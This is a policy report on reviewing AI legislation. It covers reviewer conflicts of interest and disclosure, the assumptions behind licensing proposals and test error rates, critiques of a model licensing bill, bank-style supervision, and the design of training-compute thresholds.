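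The framework also covers lobbying by lawyers, media companies, universities, health-care providers and other professions whose income AI threatens. An organiser who invites a professional association to speak for an affected group may therefore be inviting another industry with its own income to protect.

Tran and colleagues partly defend companies' written comments. Those comments contain less evidence than other people's, the opposite of what we would expect if companies were overwhelming agencies with technical material. Companies are also not unusual in citing themselves. Thirty-eight organisations accounted for 55 per cent of all self-citations, of which 13 were civil society groups and 10 were businesses. But public comments are only the part of lobbying that outsiders can see, and companies can persuade legislators in private without citing evidence.

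Critics of safety philanthropy mainly object that its funding is too concentrated. A panel made up of GovAI, a UCLA law fellow, an MIT researcher and someone from the Safe AI Forum would look varied, but Open Philanthropy could have paid for part of everyone's work. The donor could influence the review without instructing anyone, because it decides which questions have full-time researchers. A bill's catastrophic-risk clauses might then get much closer attention than its effect on small developers.

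Safety donors can answer that they sell no AI models and do not profit from any particular threshold or licensing rule. They publish their grants, and critics rely on those records to make the charge. The donors can also say that they fund people who already worry about AI risk and don't pay anyone to change their mind.

Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder who funded GovAI's 2025 grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, and Moskovitz took part in it. Their donations may have nothing to do with those investments, but readers of a review that favours or harms Anthropic would want to know about the investments. GovAI's website lists Allan Dafoe, who works at another developer, DeepMind, as chair of its advisory board. GovAI asks people with moderate or strong conflicts of interest to stay out of the affected decisions, and asks those with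 strong conflicts not to give an opinion either.

The defense that a donor is only funding people who already agree with it applies equally to industry. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that companies don't need to change anyone's mind, because they can support people whose sincere views happen to match their own. If this is a problem when Google does it, it is also a problem when a foundation does it. The remaining difference is that a company usually gains money from a weak rule, while a foundation usually gains a policy it believes in, but beliefs can be just as hard to give up as money. It seems more useful to count a panel's independent sources of money than to argue about which kind is free of bias.

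### What disclosure does to trust

Barrios and colleagues ran the most detailed experiment on how readers react to such ties. They gave economists and a representative sample of about 1,500 Americans, a figure reported by Chicago Booth, nine short descriptions of research findings and asked how much they believed each one. They then disclosed a conflict of interest, chosen at random from several versions, and asked how the disclosure changed their belief.

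On average, a conflict of interest reduced trust by 28 per cent. A $10,000 consulting fee cut trust by 37 per cent, and a $1 million fee cut it by only 44 per cent. Control over the work mattered more than the size of the payment. When a company supplied private data and kept the right to review the paper, trust fell by 52 per cent. When the company gave up that right, trust rose by 12 per cent. Political ties reduced trust by 17 per cent on average.

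These are reactions to hypothetical papers, and the questions prompted respondents to think about bias. Nobody has shown that a legislator reading a critique of a bill would react the same way. Still, the results suggest that when an interested party pays for a review, a small fee makes it little more credible than a large one would, so an organiser gains little by keeping fees low. The contract should instead say that the payer may not edit, delay or withhold the review. Unpaid review has its own bias, because companies can assign salaried staff to read a bill, but a tenants' group or a small developer often can't. Paying reviewers who lack that support makes the panel more representative.

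Disclosure can also mislead readers into ignoring sound work. In a 2012 survey that Barrios and colleagues describe, Aaron Kesselheim and co-authors asked 500 doctors about drug trials and found them half as willing to prescribe a drug after an industry-funded trial as after one funded by the US National Institutes of Health. Kesselheim's team argued that a trial's rigour should matter more than its funder, and that blanket distrust could keep good research out of practice (Medical Xpress, *Can disclosure hurt the translation of research?*, 2012). The equivalent mistake in AI policy would be to dismiss a company's objection to an unworkable test because the company made it.

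Readers also have to believe the disclosures. Only 2 per cent of the economists whom Barrios and colleagues surveyed thought that academic economists disclose their conflicts properly. Readers therefore distrust honest reviewers because of other people's omissions. An organiser can help honest reviewers by asking every reviewer the same questions and publishing the answers.

### Comparing the safeguards

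OMB's bulletin has the most detailed rules. It adopts the National Academy of Sciences' definition of a conflict of interest as any interest, financial or otherwise, that could impair a reviewer's objectivity or create an unfair competitive advantage. Agencies must look at reviewers' investments, employers, consulting, expert-witness work, speaking fees and grants. They should also rotate reviewers. An agency's own scientists generally can't review the most influential assessments, which include any that could have an impact of more than $500 million in a year. If an agency can't get the expertise it needs without accepting a conflict, it should consider disclosing the conflict publicly.

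The rule on grants is the most instructive for AI. OMB's first draft, in 2003, would have excluded scientists who had received money from the agency concerned. COGR, an association of research universities, described this as one of the draft's most contentious parts. OMB dropped the exclusion after receiving 187 comments. The universities had an interest in the outcome, but their objection was reasonable because the rule would have removed many of the best-qualified people. The later text treats a grant as generally harmless if the scientist designed the research and won the grant in open, peer-reviewed competition. The Center for Effective Government's *OMB's Peer Review Proposal Improved But Still Flawed* notes that OMB still urged caution about scientists with consulting contracts. The final version also required agencies to disclose reviewers' identities, according to the Congressional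 Research Service's *Peer Review* (2005).

By that reasoning, general support from a foundation falls somewhere in between. The researcher chooses the projects, which is good for independence, but the donor alone decides whether to renew the funding, without an outside panel.

OMB wants reviewers to judge the science and leave policy, such as how much precaution to take, to the government. This part of the bulletin is hard to apply to AI bills, which mix the two. For example, a threshold of $1 billion in damage is a policy choice, but whether anyone could prove that damage was imminent is a technical question. Organisers can ask reviewers to mark which objections concern the bill's goal and which concern the means.

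Balanced panels are the most familiar safeguard, and people expect too much from them. When OMB asks for balance, it means a range of respected scientific views, not an equal number of seats for each interest group. Reviewers with opposing views are good at finding each other's mistakes but do less to reassure the public. Smithsonian Magazine's *People Don't Trust Scientific Research When Companies Are Involved* describes experiments on trust in research into trans fats and genetically modified food. Adding a partner from outside industry to a company's project raised trust only slightly, and adding a government partner had no substantial effect. The experimenters had chosen a company with a good reputation.

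Pooled funding combines money from several donors into one fund, and blind funding also keeps donors and reviewers from knowing about each other. Both can weaken a donor's influence over a reviewer, but they can also hide it. Tobacco companies pooled their money in the Council for Tobacco Research. Abdalla and Abdalla recount that company lawyers often chose its projects and refused proposals that acknowledged smoking was dangerous. *The UK public's trust in tobacco industry involvement in science* reported an experiment in which people trusted a research foundation less once they understood that its money came from the tobacco industry.

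A better model is the Health Effects Institute, which OMB names as a respected third party that could do an assessment. The US Environmental Protection Agency and the motor industry fund it jointly, so its main funders have different interests. A comparable fund for AI review would need money from both developers and safety donors, and someone other than the donors would need to choose the reviewers. The fund should disclose its donors publicly, even if it doesn't identify them to the people it pays.

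Publishing every review stops a drafter from quoting only the favourable ones. OMB generally lets agencies release comments without attributing them, provided that they name the reviewers. For the most influential assessments, agencies must also post the questions they asked, the reviewers' report and their own response. Publication makes reviewers somewhat less candid, but it is the only one of these safeguards that lets a reader check an argument without trusting its author. The next safeguard is independent selection of reviewers. OMB allows agencies to hire an outside body to pick them, whereas the European Commission's Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which checks impact assessments, sits inside the institution whose work it examines.

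For most AI bills, it probably makes sense to accept reviewers with conflicts of interest, have someone other than the drafter choose them, and publish their reviews. An organiser should exclude people only when they have a direct stake and someone else has the same knowledge. Before sending out the draft, the organiser needs enough information to judge whether both conditions are met.

### A disclosure checklist

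Each reviewer should answer these questions in writing, and the organiser should publish the answers with the reviews:

1. Who employs you, and on which boards or advisory councils do you sit, paid or unpaid?
2. Which donors supplied more than a tenth of your organisation's income in the past two years, and how much did each give? If the money came through another fund, who gave it to that fund?
3. In the past five years, have you or your organisation received fees, grants, data, computing time or special model access from a company the draft would cover, or from its trade association?
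4. Do you, your close family or, as far as you know, your organisation's main donors hold shares in an AI company?
5. Who is paying for this review, how much, and can the payer see, change or stop it before publication?
6. Did you help to write this draft, a competing one or an earlier version? Have you advised anyone who did?
7. What have you already said in public about this proposal or its main mechanism?
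8. Are you discussing a job with a company the law would regulate, or with a body it would create or fund?
9. Which parts of the draft did you leave alone because of a conflict?

The organiser should answer three more:

1. Who chose the reviewers, and who turned down the invitation?
2. How many of the reviewers share a main donor?
3. Which of the five kinds of knowledge does the panel lack?

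## Testing what a licensing proposal assumes

A rule against releasing dangerous AI models without a permit works only if someone can tell which models are dangerous, decide on applications quickly and catch developers who never apply. Most licensing proposals don't state such conditions, so a reviewer has to write them down and then check whether they hold.

*Frontier AI Regulation: Managing Emerging Risks to Public Safety*, a July 2023 paper, is a good proposal to practise on because critics attacked it both for going too far and for not going far enough. Its 24 authors worked at think tanks, universities, technology companies and a law firm. The paper proposed safety standards for frontier models, more information for regulators and ways to enforce the standards. One way to enforce them was a government licence, which a developer would need before widely deploying a model that posed a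 severe enough risk to the public.

### Writing down the conditions

The first column below lists the four questions from Narayanan and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The second summarizes the 2023 paper's answers, and the third lists what must be true for those answers to work together.

| Question | The paper's answer | What must be true |
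|---|---|---|
| Why govern? | Frontier models may gain capabilities that severely endanger the public | The danger comes from the models, and not mainly from something else that the rule leaves alone |
| What to govern? | Wide deployment of the riskiest models, and perhaps their development | Someone can measure the risk before release |
| Who governs? | Regulators, with help from outside auditors and the experts who write standards | Regulators have technical staff, and competent independent auditors exist |
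| How to govern? | Standards, disclosure to regulators, audits and licences | The standards exist before licensing starts, and regulators can detect an unlicensed release |

Most of the conditions come from comparing two answers. Comparing "why" with "how", for example, shows whether the proposed tools would reduce the harm.

The CSET team applied this method to five American proposals and published the results in November 2025. Besides the 2023 paper, they examined OpenAI's account of its own safety policies, a framework from three civil society groups, California's SB 1047 and four US senators' outline for dealing with extreme risks. Four of the five assumed that the government has enough talent for technical work such as setting standards. Four assumed that there are outside auditors who can examine AI systems, and four assumed that developers can turn general guidance into practice. The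 team doubted that auditors are ready, citing research that found they were not independent enough and their standards were poorly scoped.

All five proposals relied on risk-management standards and on developers sharing information. Only two or three relied on each of four techniques for reducing risk: preventing the theft of models, watermarking AI output, tracing a harm back to a model, and monitoring who uses large amounts of computing power. A legislature could therefore pay for standards and reporting channels now without choosing among the five.

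Only the 2023 paper and the senators' outline called for licences. The senators proposed tiered licences based on how a model performed in tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. But their outline included no penalty for developers that ignored the requirement, so it did not fully explain how licensing would work.

These counts describe five hand-picked documents, and an assumption that four of them share can still be false. The team also left out a fifth question, when to govern, because the proposals rarely discussed the order of their steps. The order matters a great deal for licensing, because if a law forbids unlicensed releases from January and the agency doesn't publish its tests until December, the law effectively bans releases for most of the year.

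An appendix to the study sorts assumptions into four kinds, which helps divide the work among a panel. Engineers can check whether a technique works, and former enforcement officials can judge whether an agency has the capacity to use it. Factual claims about the danger should go to whoever knows that danger best. The last kind concerns values, such as whether government or industry should have the main responsibility for oversight. Reviewers can point out these value judgments, but the drafter has to make them.

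### Checking fit, technology and institutions

*AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024), a law review article, develops the idea of regulatory mismatch from the Stanford HAI brief. It provides three tests for the items on the list: whether a rule fits the harm, whether the technology to comply with it exists, and whether an institution could run it.

Guha and colleagues' main example of poor fit is biological weapons. In 2023, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported that students without scientific training had questioned chatbots for an hour. The chatbots suggested four pathogens that could cause a pandemic and explained how to make them from synthetic DNA. The press covered the study widely, and it strengthened calls for licensing. Guha and colleagues then found substantially similar pointers on Wikipedia. If a model adds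 little to what a library offers, licensing the model won't do much to stop an attack, and controls on laboratories or suppliers of materials might do more.

That comparison used a chatbot from 2023, so its result is weak evidence about current models. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had powerful hacking abilities. The Center for American Progress, a left-of-centre think tank, traces the June executive order to that announcement. Unlike Wikipedia, a model with these abilities can break into a computer network. The comparison is still worth making. For each harm a bill names, a reviewer can ask what someone could do with the newest models that they couldn't do without them.

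A rule can also require licences from the wrong companies. A 2023 bill by Senators Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham would have required licences only from "dominant" platforms, defined by their users and sales. Guha and colleagues point out that OpenAI was fairly obscure before it released ChatGPT. A developer in that position could release an important model without needing a licence.

Licensing general-purpose models is technically harder than licensing most products. Engineers design car crash tests to imitate common accidents, because they know what people do with cars. Nobody has a full list of what people will do with a general-purpose model, so it is difficult to write a standard in advance. Developers also update their models often, and a small change can alter how a model behaves, so the law has to define which updates need a new licence.

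The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already faces this problem with medical devices that use AI. It approved the first in 1995 and had approved 950 by August 2024. It has begun to let manufacturers get certain future updates approved along with the original device, but not changes to the setting where the device is used or the kind of patient it is used for. That restriction is workable for software that reads X-rays, but it would be hard to apply to a general-purpose model, which people use in new settings as soon as it is available to the public.

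The FDA's speed is also relevant to whether an institution could run the scheme. Its median review of a drug application took 2.8 years between 1986 and 1992. By 2018 the median for standard applications was 10.1 months, but researchers found that the agency may have saved time by relying on weaker evidence. An AI licensing office would face the same choice between speed and stronger evidence, with less experience. It would probably also receive a growing number of applications, because smaller models keep catching up with larger ones. It would struggle to stop developers abroad from ignoring it.

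By these tests, the 2023 paper does fairly well on fit, because it reserves licences for severe risks. It does worse on technology. It acknowledges that developers can't anticipate every dangerous capability, and it depends on standards that had yet to be written. On institutions, it is more candid than most proposals. It says that auditors would need time and money, and it suggests subsidies to help small organisations with the cost of a licence. A reviewer in 2023 could reasonably have recommended going ahead with standards and disclosure but holding back the licence until there was a test to base it on.

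### Too strong or too weak

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, thought the paper's approach was too strong. Guha and colleagues cite his July 2023 essay, *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, when they discuss the trade-off between openness and control. Open access lets malicious or careless people use a model, but it also lets outsiders find its faults, as has happened in cybersecurity. A licensing regime that keeps models closed may therefore leave some dangers undiscovered. It could also restrict the most capable systems to the few companies that can afford to apply for a license.

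Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes about AI companies' safety practices, thought the paper too weak. He objected that it supported licensing half-heartedly, proposed no government oversight of training runs and didn't discuss when a developer should stop training. Much of its enforcement, such as fines or public criticism, came after a violation, and he argued that the law has to prevent violations if a single one could kill everyone.

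One co-author replied that no scheme achieves perfect compliance, and that it wasn't necessary for the models of 2023 and the near future. Markus Anderljung, the paper's first author, conceded more. He thought the world would need something like licensing for deployment, and ideally for decisions to train particularly risky models too. Cloud companies might have to check that customers buying a lot of computing power had a licence. He described this as a more intense version of the paper's proposals, but worried about imposing rules while the requirements were still so undeveloped.

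Anderljung also explained why the paper hadn't gone that far. Its main purpose was to get people from many organisations to publicly support regulating frontier models, and getting so many authors to agree tends to weaken the recommendations. He thought the broad support was worth having weaker recommendations, partly because people suspect ulterior motives when only companies call for regulation.

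His reply shows that a consensus text may not reflect what its authors believe. A reviewer who takes a mild licensing clause at face value may spend weeks on a provision that half the authors regard as a first step. It is quicker to ask several authors separately which clause they would strengthen if writing alone.

Better drafting couldn't have satisfied both Howard and Stein-Perlman, because they disagreed about how dangerous the models would become. But the bill could delay licensing until a model shows a specified capability on a specified test, which would force both sides to say in advance what evidence would change their minds.

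### What happens when the test makes mistakes

Even a good test will pass some dangerous models and fail some safe ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that developers submit 100 models and 5 are dangerous. The agency's test catches 80 per cent of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the safe ones.

| | Held back | Licensed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Safe | 9.5 | 85.5 | 95 |
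| Total | 13.5 | 86.5 | 100 |

(The half model is an average over many such batches.)

The agency holds back 13.5 models, only 4 of which are dangerous. About 70 per cent of its refusals are therefore mistakes, even though the test catches most of the dangerous models. Officials who keep losing arguments with developers of safe models may start to approve everything. The dangerous model that passed now has a government licence, which may make its users less careful.

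Whether licensing is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Let *D* be the average harm from releasing a dangerous model, and *S* the average harm from holding back a safe one. Compared with no rule, and ignoring the cost of running the agency, licensing is worthwhile if 4*D* is greater than 9.5*S*. This means that releasing a dangerous model must do more than about 2.4 times as much harm as holding back a safe one. Licensing easily meets this condition if a dangerous model would cause a catastrophe and a safe one would be delayed by a few months.

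If dangerous models are rarer, say 1 in 100, the same test on average stops 0.8 dangerous models and holds back 9.9 safe ones, so *D* has to be more than 12 times *S*. This is one reason to apply licensing only to a small group of high-risk models.

A bill can also undo much of what its test achieves by letting developers resubmit failed models without limit. If the test's errors were independent each time, a dangerous model would have a 1 − 0.8³ chance, or about 49 per cent, of passing at least once in three attempts. If the test always made the same mistake about the same model, the chance would stay at 20 per cent. The real chance is probably between these two figures, but it could be higher if developers learn to train for the test.

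A reviewer can ask the drafter to fill in this table with estimates and explain their sources. The drafter may have no good figures for the test's error rates, but a rough range is enough to show whether the proposal depends on a test much better than any that exists. The table leaves out models that nobody submitted.

### Reading a licensing bill clause by clause

In April 2024, the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, published a model bill for licensing AI. It would have created a federal agency and sorted AI systems into four levels of concern. Developers of medium-concern systems would have had to register their training plans and test the systems every month. If a system scored 80 per cent on any of the specified benchmarks, they would have had to stop training and report the result. High-concern systems would have needed separate permits for hardware, for training, for deployment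 and for possessing the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

Zvi Mowshowitz, who later criticised Anthropic's draft bill, went through this one in *RTFB* (2024). He supported much of its aim, including mandatory insurance, but found problems that a summary would have left out.

The bill required a new training permit if a developer added "features", but it didn't clearly define the term. Mowshowitz asked Google's Gemini model to interpret it. Its speculative answer was that even a new button for clearing the chat history might count, while making the model faster would not, although he thought speed mattered more for safety. That answer is no evidence of how a court would rule, but it does show how much the bill left open to interpretation.

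A shorter form, of less than two pages, was available for systems such as weather forecasters, fraud detectors and image generators. Mowshowitz objected that the list classified systems by their purpose, when the danger depends on what they can do. He also noticed that the agency had to review its thresholds every year and correct any that were inadequate, but didn't have to relax those that had become unnecessary. The rules could easily have become stricter over time without anyone deciding that they should.

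His main concern was how the agency would decide on applications. The bill required it to score each one on factors that included the applicant's reputation and its demonstrated ability to forecast what its models could do. A company could follow every rule, spend heavily on training and still be refused. Newcomers would have no record to show, and officials could mark down a company they disliked.

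Mowshowitz didn't think drafters could fully avoid this problem. If the criteria are fixed, a determined company will satisfy the wording and defeat the purpose, so the rules have to be stricter for everyone. Giving officials discretion lets them respond to bad faith, but also lets them reward friends. He wanted more of the bill's scoring factors turned into definite requirements. That seems right for things an inspector can check, such as protection against theft. It is less practical for judging whether a new kind of model is safe, so a bill that leaves that judgment to officials should at least require them to give written reasons and allow an appeal.

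Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the bill an "abjectly unconstitutional system of prior restraint". Prior restraint means requiring people to get official permission before they speak. Mowshowitz answered that some critics call every bill unconstitutional, so their warnings carry little information. He wished reviewers would give the probability that a court would strike a bill down. Duffield could still have been right, and an organiser would need a constitutional lawyer to check.

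Mowshowitz also openly acknowledged skipping sections he took to be standard, including those on how the agency makes rules. A panel should read those sections, because in a licensing bill they determine how easily officials can rewrite the criteria after it becomes law.

### Supervision instead of a permit

A 2026 opinion article in the Wall Street Journal suggested supervising frontier developers much as governments supervise banks. Bank examiners deal with a firm continually, read its confidential records and can order it to fix a problem before there is a crisis. They don't have to settle everything in one decision before a product goes on sale.

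In *Regulating AI Development*, Koonin (2026) calls supervising AI companies like banks a thoughtful alternative to testing each model before release. He doubts that release tests could cover so many risks and uses or keep up with such fast development. But he finds that the banking comparison depends on an unstated condition. Supervisors have power over banks because banks need charters, deposit insurance and access to the central bank. An AI company that found supervision intolerable could move abroad or publish its model openly. Supervisors would also have no authority over the many developers in other countries.

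Koonin would keep the examiners for a more limited purpose. Frontier developers operating in the United States would have to keep detailed records of their models' capabilities, safety tests and incidents, and a designated government body could read them in confidence. He says this would make domestic companies more accountable but wouldn't control AI development worldwide. He also warns that documentation rules often become convoluted, ineffective bureaucracy and, at worst, "compliance theater".

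His objection defeats a proposal that promises global control, but a supervisor who promises less can mostly accept it. American developers may also be less free to leave than he suggests. They want American customers, and the order against Fable 5 showed that the government can force a company to withdraw a model within days of its release. Openly published models are harder to supervise. Once a developer has put a model's weights online, nobody can recall the copies, so an examiner would have to intervene before publication, which starts to look like licensing again.

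### The case for licensing

Supporters of licensing can accept many of these objections and still argue that the alternatives act too late. Fines and lawsuits are much less useful against harm that bankrupts the developer or can't be reversed, such as deaths. Koonin's point that people can copy a model in seconds is a reason to doubt that governments can control AI everywhere, but also a reason to check a model before its first release.

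Licensing also makes sense when outsiders can't judge a danger for themselves. Patients can't easily assess a surgeon before an operation, and neighbours can't inspect a nuclear plant. Guha and colleagues are cautious about licensing, but they cite studies that found better quality of service after states licensed previously unregulated health occupations. They also cite findings that returns diminish as licensing rules become stricter, which supports a small regime more than a broad one.

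Some of the technical objections may weaken with time. Guha and colleagues suggest using regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test products under a regulator's supervision, before a full licensing scheme begins. The June 2026 executive order told officials to build a benchmark for when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold. The order disclaims any intention of creating a mandatory system, but NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argues that a mandatory system would need such a benchmark.

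The most persuasive argument for licensing in 2026 is that the government has already begun to decide which models the public may use. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, called the ban on foreigners using Fable 5 chaotic. A licensing statute could give developers published criteria, a deadline for a decision and a right of appeal. Someone who fears official abuse might therefore prefer a narrow licensing law to the present arrangement. But unless the law also limits the use of export controls, developers could face both licensing and improvised export controls.

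### Where US policy stands

No US law requires a developer to get a licence before releasing a general-purpose AI model. The frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank.

The White House considered going further. Kevin Hassett, director of its National Economic Council, suggested approving AI models roughly as the FDA approves medicines. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* reports that technology companies and other White House officials resisted. The June executive order instead made sharing models with the government voluntary, and stated that it authorised no "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting". Just Security, a legal publication, adds that the president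 couldn't have imposed a licensing scheme unless a statute authorised it.

After the Commerce Department's action against Fable 5 later that month, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) concluded that the voluntary programme had become involuntary. It noted that OpenAI also appeared to be limiting GPT 5.6 to a small set of American companies at the government's request. The Center for American Progress, which usually disagrees with the foundation, likewise described an emerging system of de facto licensing.

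They are right about the effect, but the system lacks what a reviewer would need to test it. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders didn't know which models it covered, who had access to the document or whether developers could still share models with foreign governments. Even CSET's first few questions have no public answer.

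In September, senators from both parties were negotiating a more formal approach, a bill that would let the commerce secretary ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026). The draft would also have overridden state AI laws and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). The negotiators disagreed about how far to go, but Gold still thought the bill was the most likely route to a law that year (*Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, 2026). The same month, OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory national rules that included "pre-deployment evaluation gates" (Stanciuc, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, 2026).

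A power to block models is weaker than a licensing regime, although news reports often treat them alike. A developer can release a model under a blocking power unless the government acts, but under a licensing regime it has to wait until the government acts. If the agency is short of staff, a blocking power lets dangerous models through, while a licensing regime delays safe ones. An evaluation gate could work either way, depending on whether the developer only has to complete the test or must also wait for someone to approve the result. A reviewer should check which kind of rule a draft contains by looking for the clause that determines what happens when the agency misses its deadline. If the draft has no such clause, the reviewer should request one before any other change.

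## Testing compute thresholds and chip-based controls

A law that requires dangerous AI models to be tested or licensed has to specify which models it covers, and many recent drafts do that with a compute threshold. A reviewer should check whether danger rises with compute, whether all developers would count compute the same way, how soon the threshold will go out of date, and whether anyone but the developer can verify the count. Controls on chips depend mainly on verification.

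### Counting the operations

For most language models, a simple rule gives the approximate training compute:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the words or word fragments it trains on. For each token, each parameter takes part in about two operations (a multiplication and an addition) when the model makes a prediction, and about four more when the training program works out how to adjust that parameter.

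Take a model with 400 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

The EU's AI Act sets its training compute threshold at 10^25 operations, while California, New York and Illinois set theirs at 10^26. The developer of a model between the two thresholds would have to notify the European Commission, assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents, but the model would not fall under those states' frontier rules.

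An inspector can also estimate compute from the hardware. Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that one Nvidia A100, an older AI chip, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full speed. At that speed, the example model would need about 190,000 chip-weeks. Real chips run well below full speed, so the bills should show more chip-weeks than that. If they show far fewer, the developer would need to explain the difference.

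The formula leaves some legal questions open. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) asks how to count compute for a "mixture of experts", a model that uses only some of its parameters for each token. If the example model used a tenth of its parameters for each token, counting all of them would give 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP and counting only the active ones would give 3.6 × 10^24. The EU's threshold lies between the two. Hooker recommends counting all the experts. She also asks who adds up the total when one developer trains a model and another continues the training, and whether a product made of several models counts as one.

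Heim and Koessler think the exact method of counting compute isn't critical, because compute for the largest training runs grows about fourfold a year. That is reasonable for a company far above the threshold, but a company close to it needs to know which method applies before it starts training. They would count only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of data, because developers fine-tune the same model many times and recounting each version would be a heavy burden. A recital in the EU's law, by contrast, includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data in the total. A draft law that sets a compute threshold is incomplete unless it specifies which of these methods to use.

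### How quickly the number ages

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute. Suppose the amount needed falls by a factor of three each year. A developer could match the example model with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP after one year and 4 × 10^24 after two. An equally capable model would fall below the EU's threshold after about 14 months.

Threefold a year is a common estimate, but researchers disagree widely. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) traces it to a 2024 study that found a factor of 2.83 a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two to six, and *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites a 2025 estimate of about six. *The Closing Window* (2026) collects estimates from three to 60. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared individual models directly and got estimates from two to 400, with a median of about ten, but it calls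 this method "quite unreliable".

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Where the rate comes from | Time for the example to fall below 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | Low end of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 22 months |
| 3-fold | The common estimate | 14 months |
| 6-fold | *From AGI to ASI* | 9 months |
| 10-fold | Median in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 7 months |
| 60-fold | High end in *The Closing Window* | 4 months |

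Legislatures rarely amend a statute within two years, so even the slowest of these rates is a problem for a threshold that only legislatures can change.

The rate may also differ between large and small models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* estimates that two innovations could account for most of the progress between 2017 and 2023, and that both help more as training runs get bigger. If so, some of the measured progress comes from larger training runs, and small developers gain less than the measured rate suggests.

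As the largest training runs keep growing, a compute threshold would cover more and more models, even while missing a growing number of capable models below it. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast that 165 models would exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 would exceed 10^26. An agency with staff to examine ten models a year could not review them all.

Heim and Koessler point out that it isn't obvious whether a compute threshold should be raised or lowered over time. A threshold meant to cover every model with a certain ability should fall as methods improve, while one meant to cover the newest and least understood models should rise with the frontier. The drafter has to choose between these aims, because an official who can change the threshold but doesn't know its purpose can justify moving it either way. The EU's law lets the Commission amend its threshold, and Heim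 and Koessler suggest that regulators review theirs at least every couple of months. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, whose draft drew comments on thresholds from LawAI, calls thresholds "often imperfect but necessary" and recommends that governments be able to replace the metric as well as the number.

### Does compute track risk?

Hooker published her essay in July 2024, when she ran the research arm of Cohere, an AI developer. The company turned it into a primer for policymakers, *The Limits of Thresholds*. Heim and Koessler worked at GovAI, which gets most of its funding from Open Philanthropy. Hooker sought comments from people with different views of thresholds and thanked Heim for his comments. Heim and Koessler respond to her by name in a later version of their paper.

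Hooker mainly argues that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changing fast. Better data, fine-tuning and access to tools can make a model more capable with little extra training compute. On one public leaderboard, the best small models went from an average score of about 39 per cent to 77 per cent in two years. Llama-3 8B, which has 8 billion parameters, easily outperformed Falcon 180B, which has 180 billion.

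Those comparisons count only parameters, but training compute also depends on the amount of training data. A small model trained on much more text can use as much compute as a large one, so the gap in compute may be smaller than it looks. The comparisons are still good evidence that nobody should judge a model by size alone.

Hooker's argument about prediction is harder to answer. Researchers can predict fairly well how additional compute will reduce a model's errors in guessing the next word. They are much worse at predicting when a given ability will appear, and they often have data on fewer than 100 models. So nobody can show that danger begins at 10^26 rather than at some other number, and Hooker found that no policy that used 10^25 or 10^26 had justified the choice. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, set a separate threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences.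 One model soon exceeded it sixfold without appearing any more dangerous than earlier ones.

Hooker would replace the fixed threshold with a relative one. Regulators would rank each year's models on an index of several measures and examine the top 5 to 10 per cent. She compares this to the EU's poverty line, which is 60 per cent of median income and so rises with incomes. But a percentile cutoff selects the same share of models whether all or none of them are dangerous. The result also depends on which models are ranked, and a developer couldn't know before training whether its model would be near the top.

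Heim and Koessler accept that compute is "a very crude proxy" for risk. More compute tends to reduce a model's errors, fewer errors tend to mean more ability, and more ability tends to mean more risk, but each link is imperfect. They defend thresholds only as an "initial filter". Crossing the threshold should lead to notification and testing, and the test results should then determine most of the precautions. Tests of dangerous abilities measure risk more directly, but they are expensive, developers can game them, and they can't be run until the model exists. A compute threshold also spares small developers, since on Heim and Koessler's optimistic assumptions about prices, a run of 10^25 operations cost about $7 million and one of 10^26 about $70 million.

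A reviewer can resolve much of the dispute by checking what the threshold triggers. Hooker's objections are decisive against a ban that depends only on the amount of compute, but much weaker against a duty to notify the government, which does little harm if the model turns out to be safe.

The defence that a compute threshold is only a first filter works better for false alarms than for misses. A harmless model above the threshold gets some unnecessary testing, but a dangerous model below it isn't tested, so nobody finds the mistake. A draft law therefore needs another way to cover models below the threshold. The EU's law lets the Commission designate models using other criteria, including their number of users. It also lets developers of models above the threshold argue that their models pose no systemic risk.

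### Compute used after training

Both papers appeared before companies began selling models that reason at length before they answer. These models use more inference-time compute, the operations a model performs while someone is using it. Hooker had already objected that thresholds ignore inference-time compute. Heim and Koessler estimated that improvements made after pre-training could raise performance as much as using 5 to 20 times the training compute, but thought these improvements were unlikely to advance a model by several generations.

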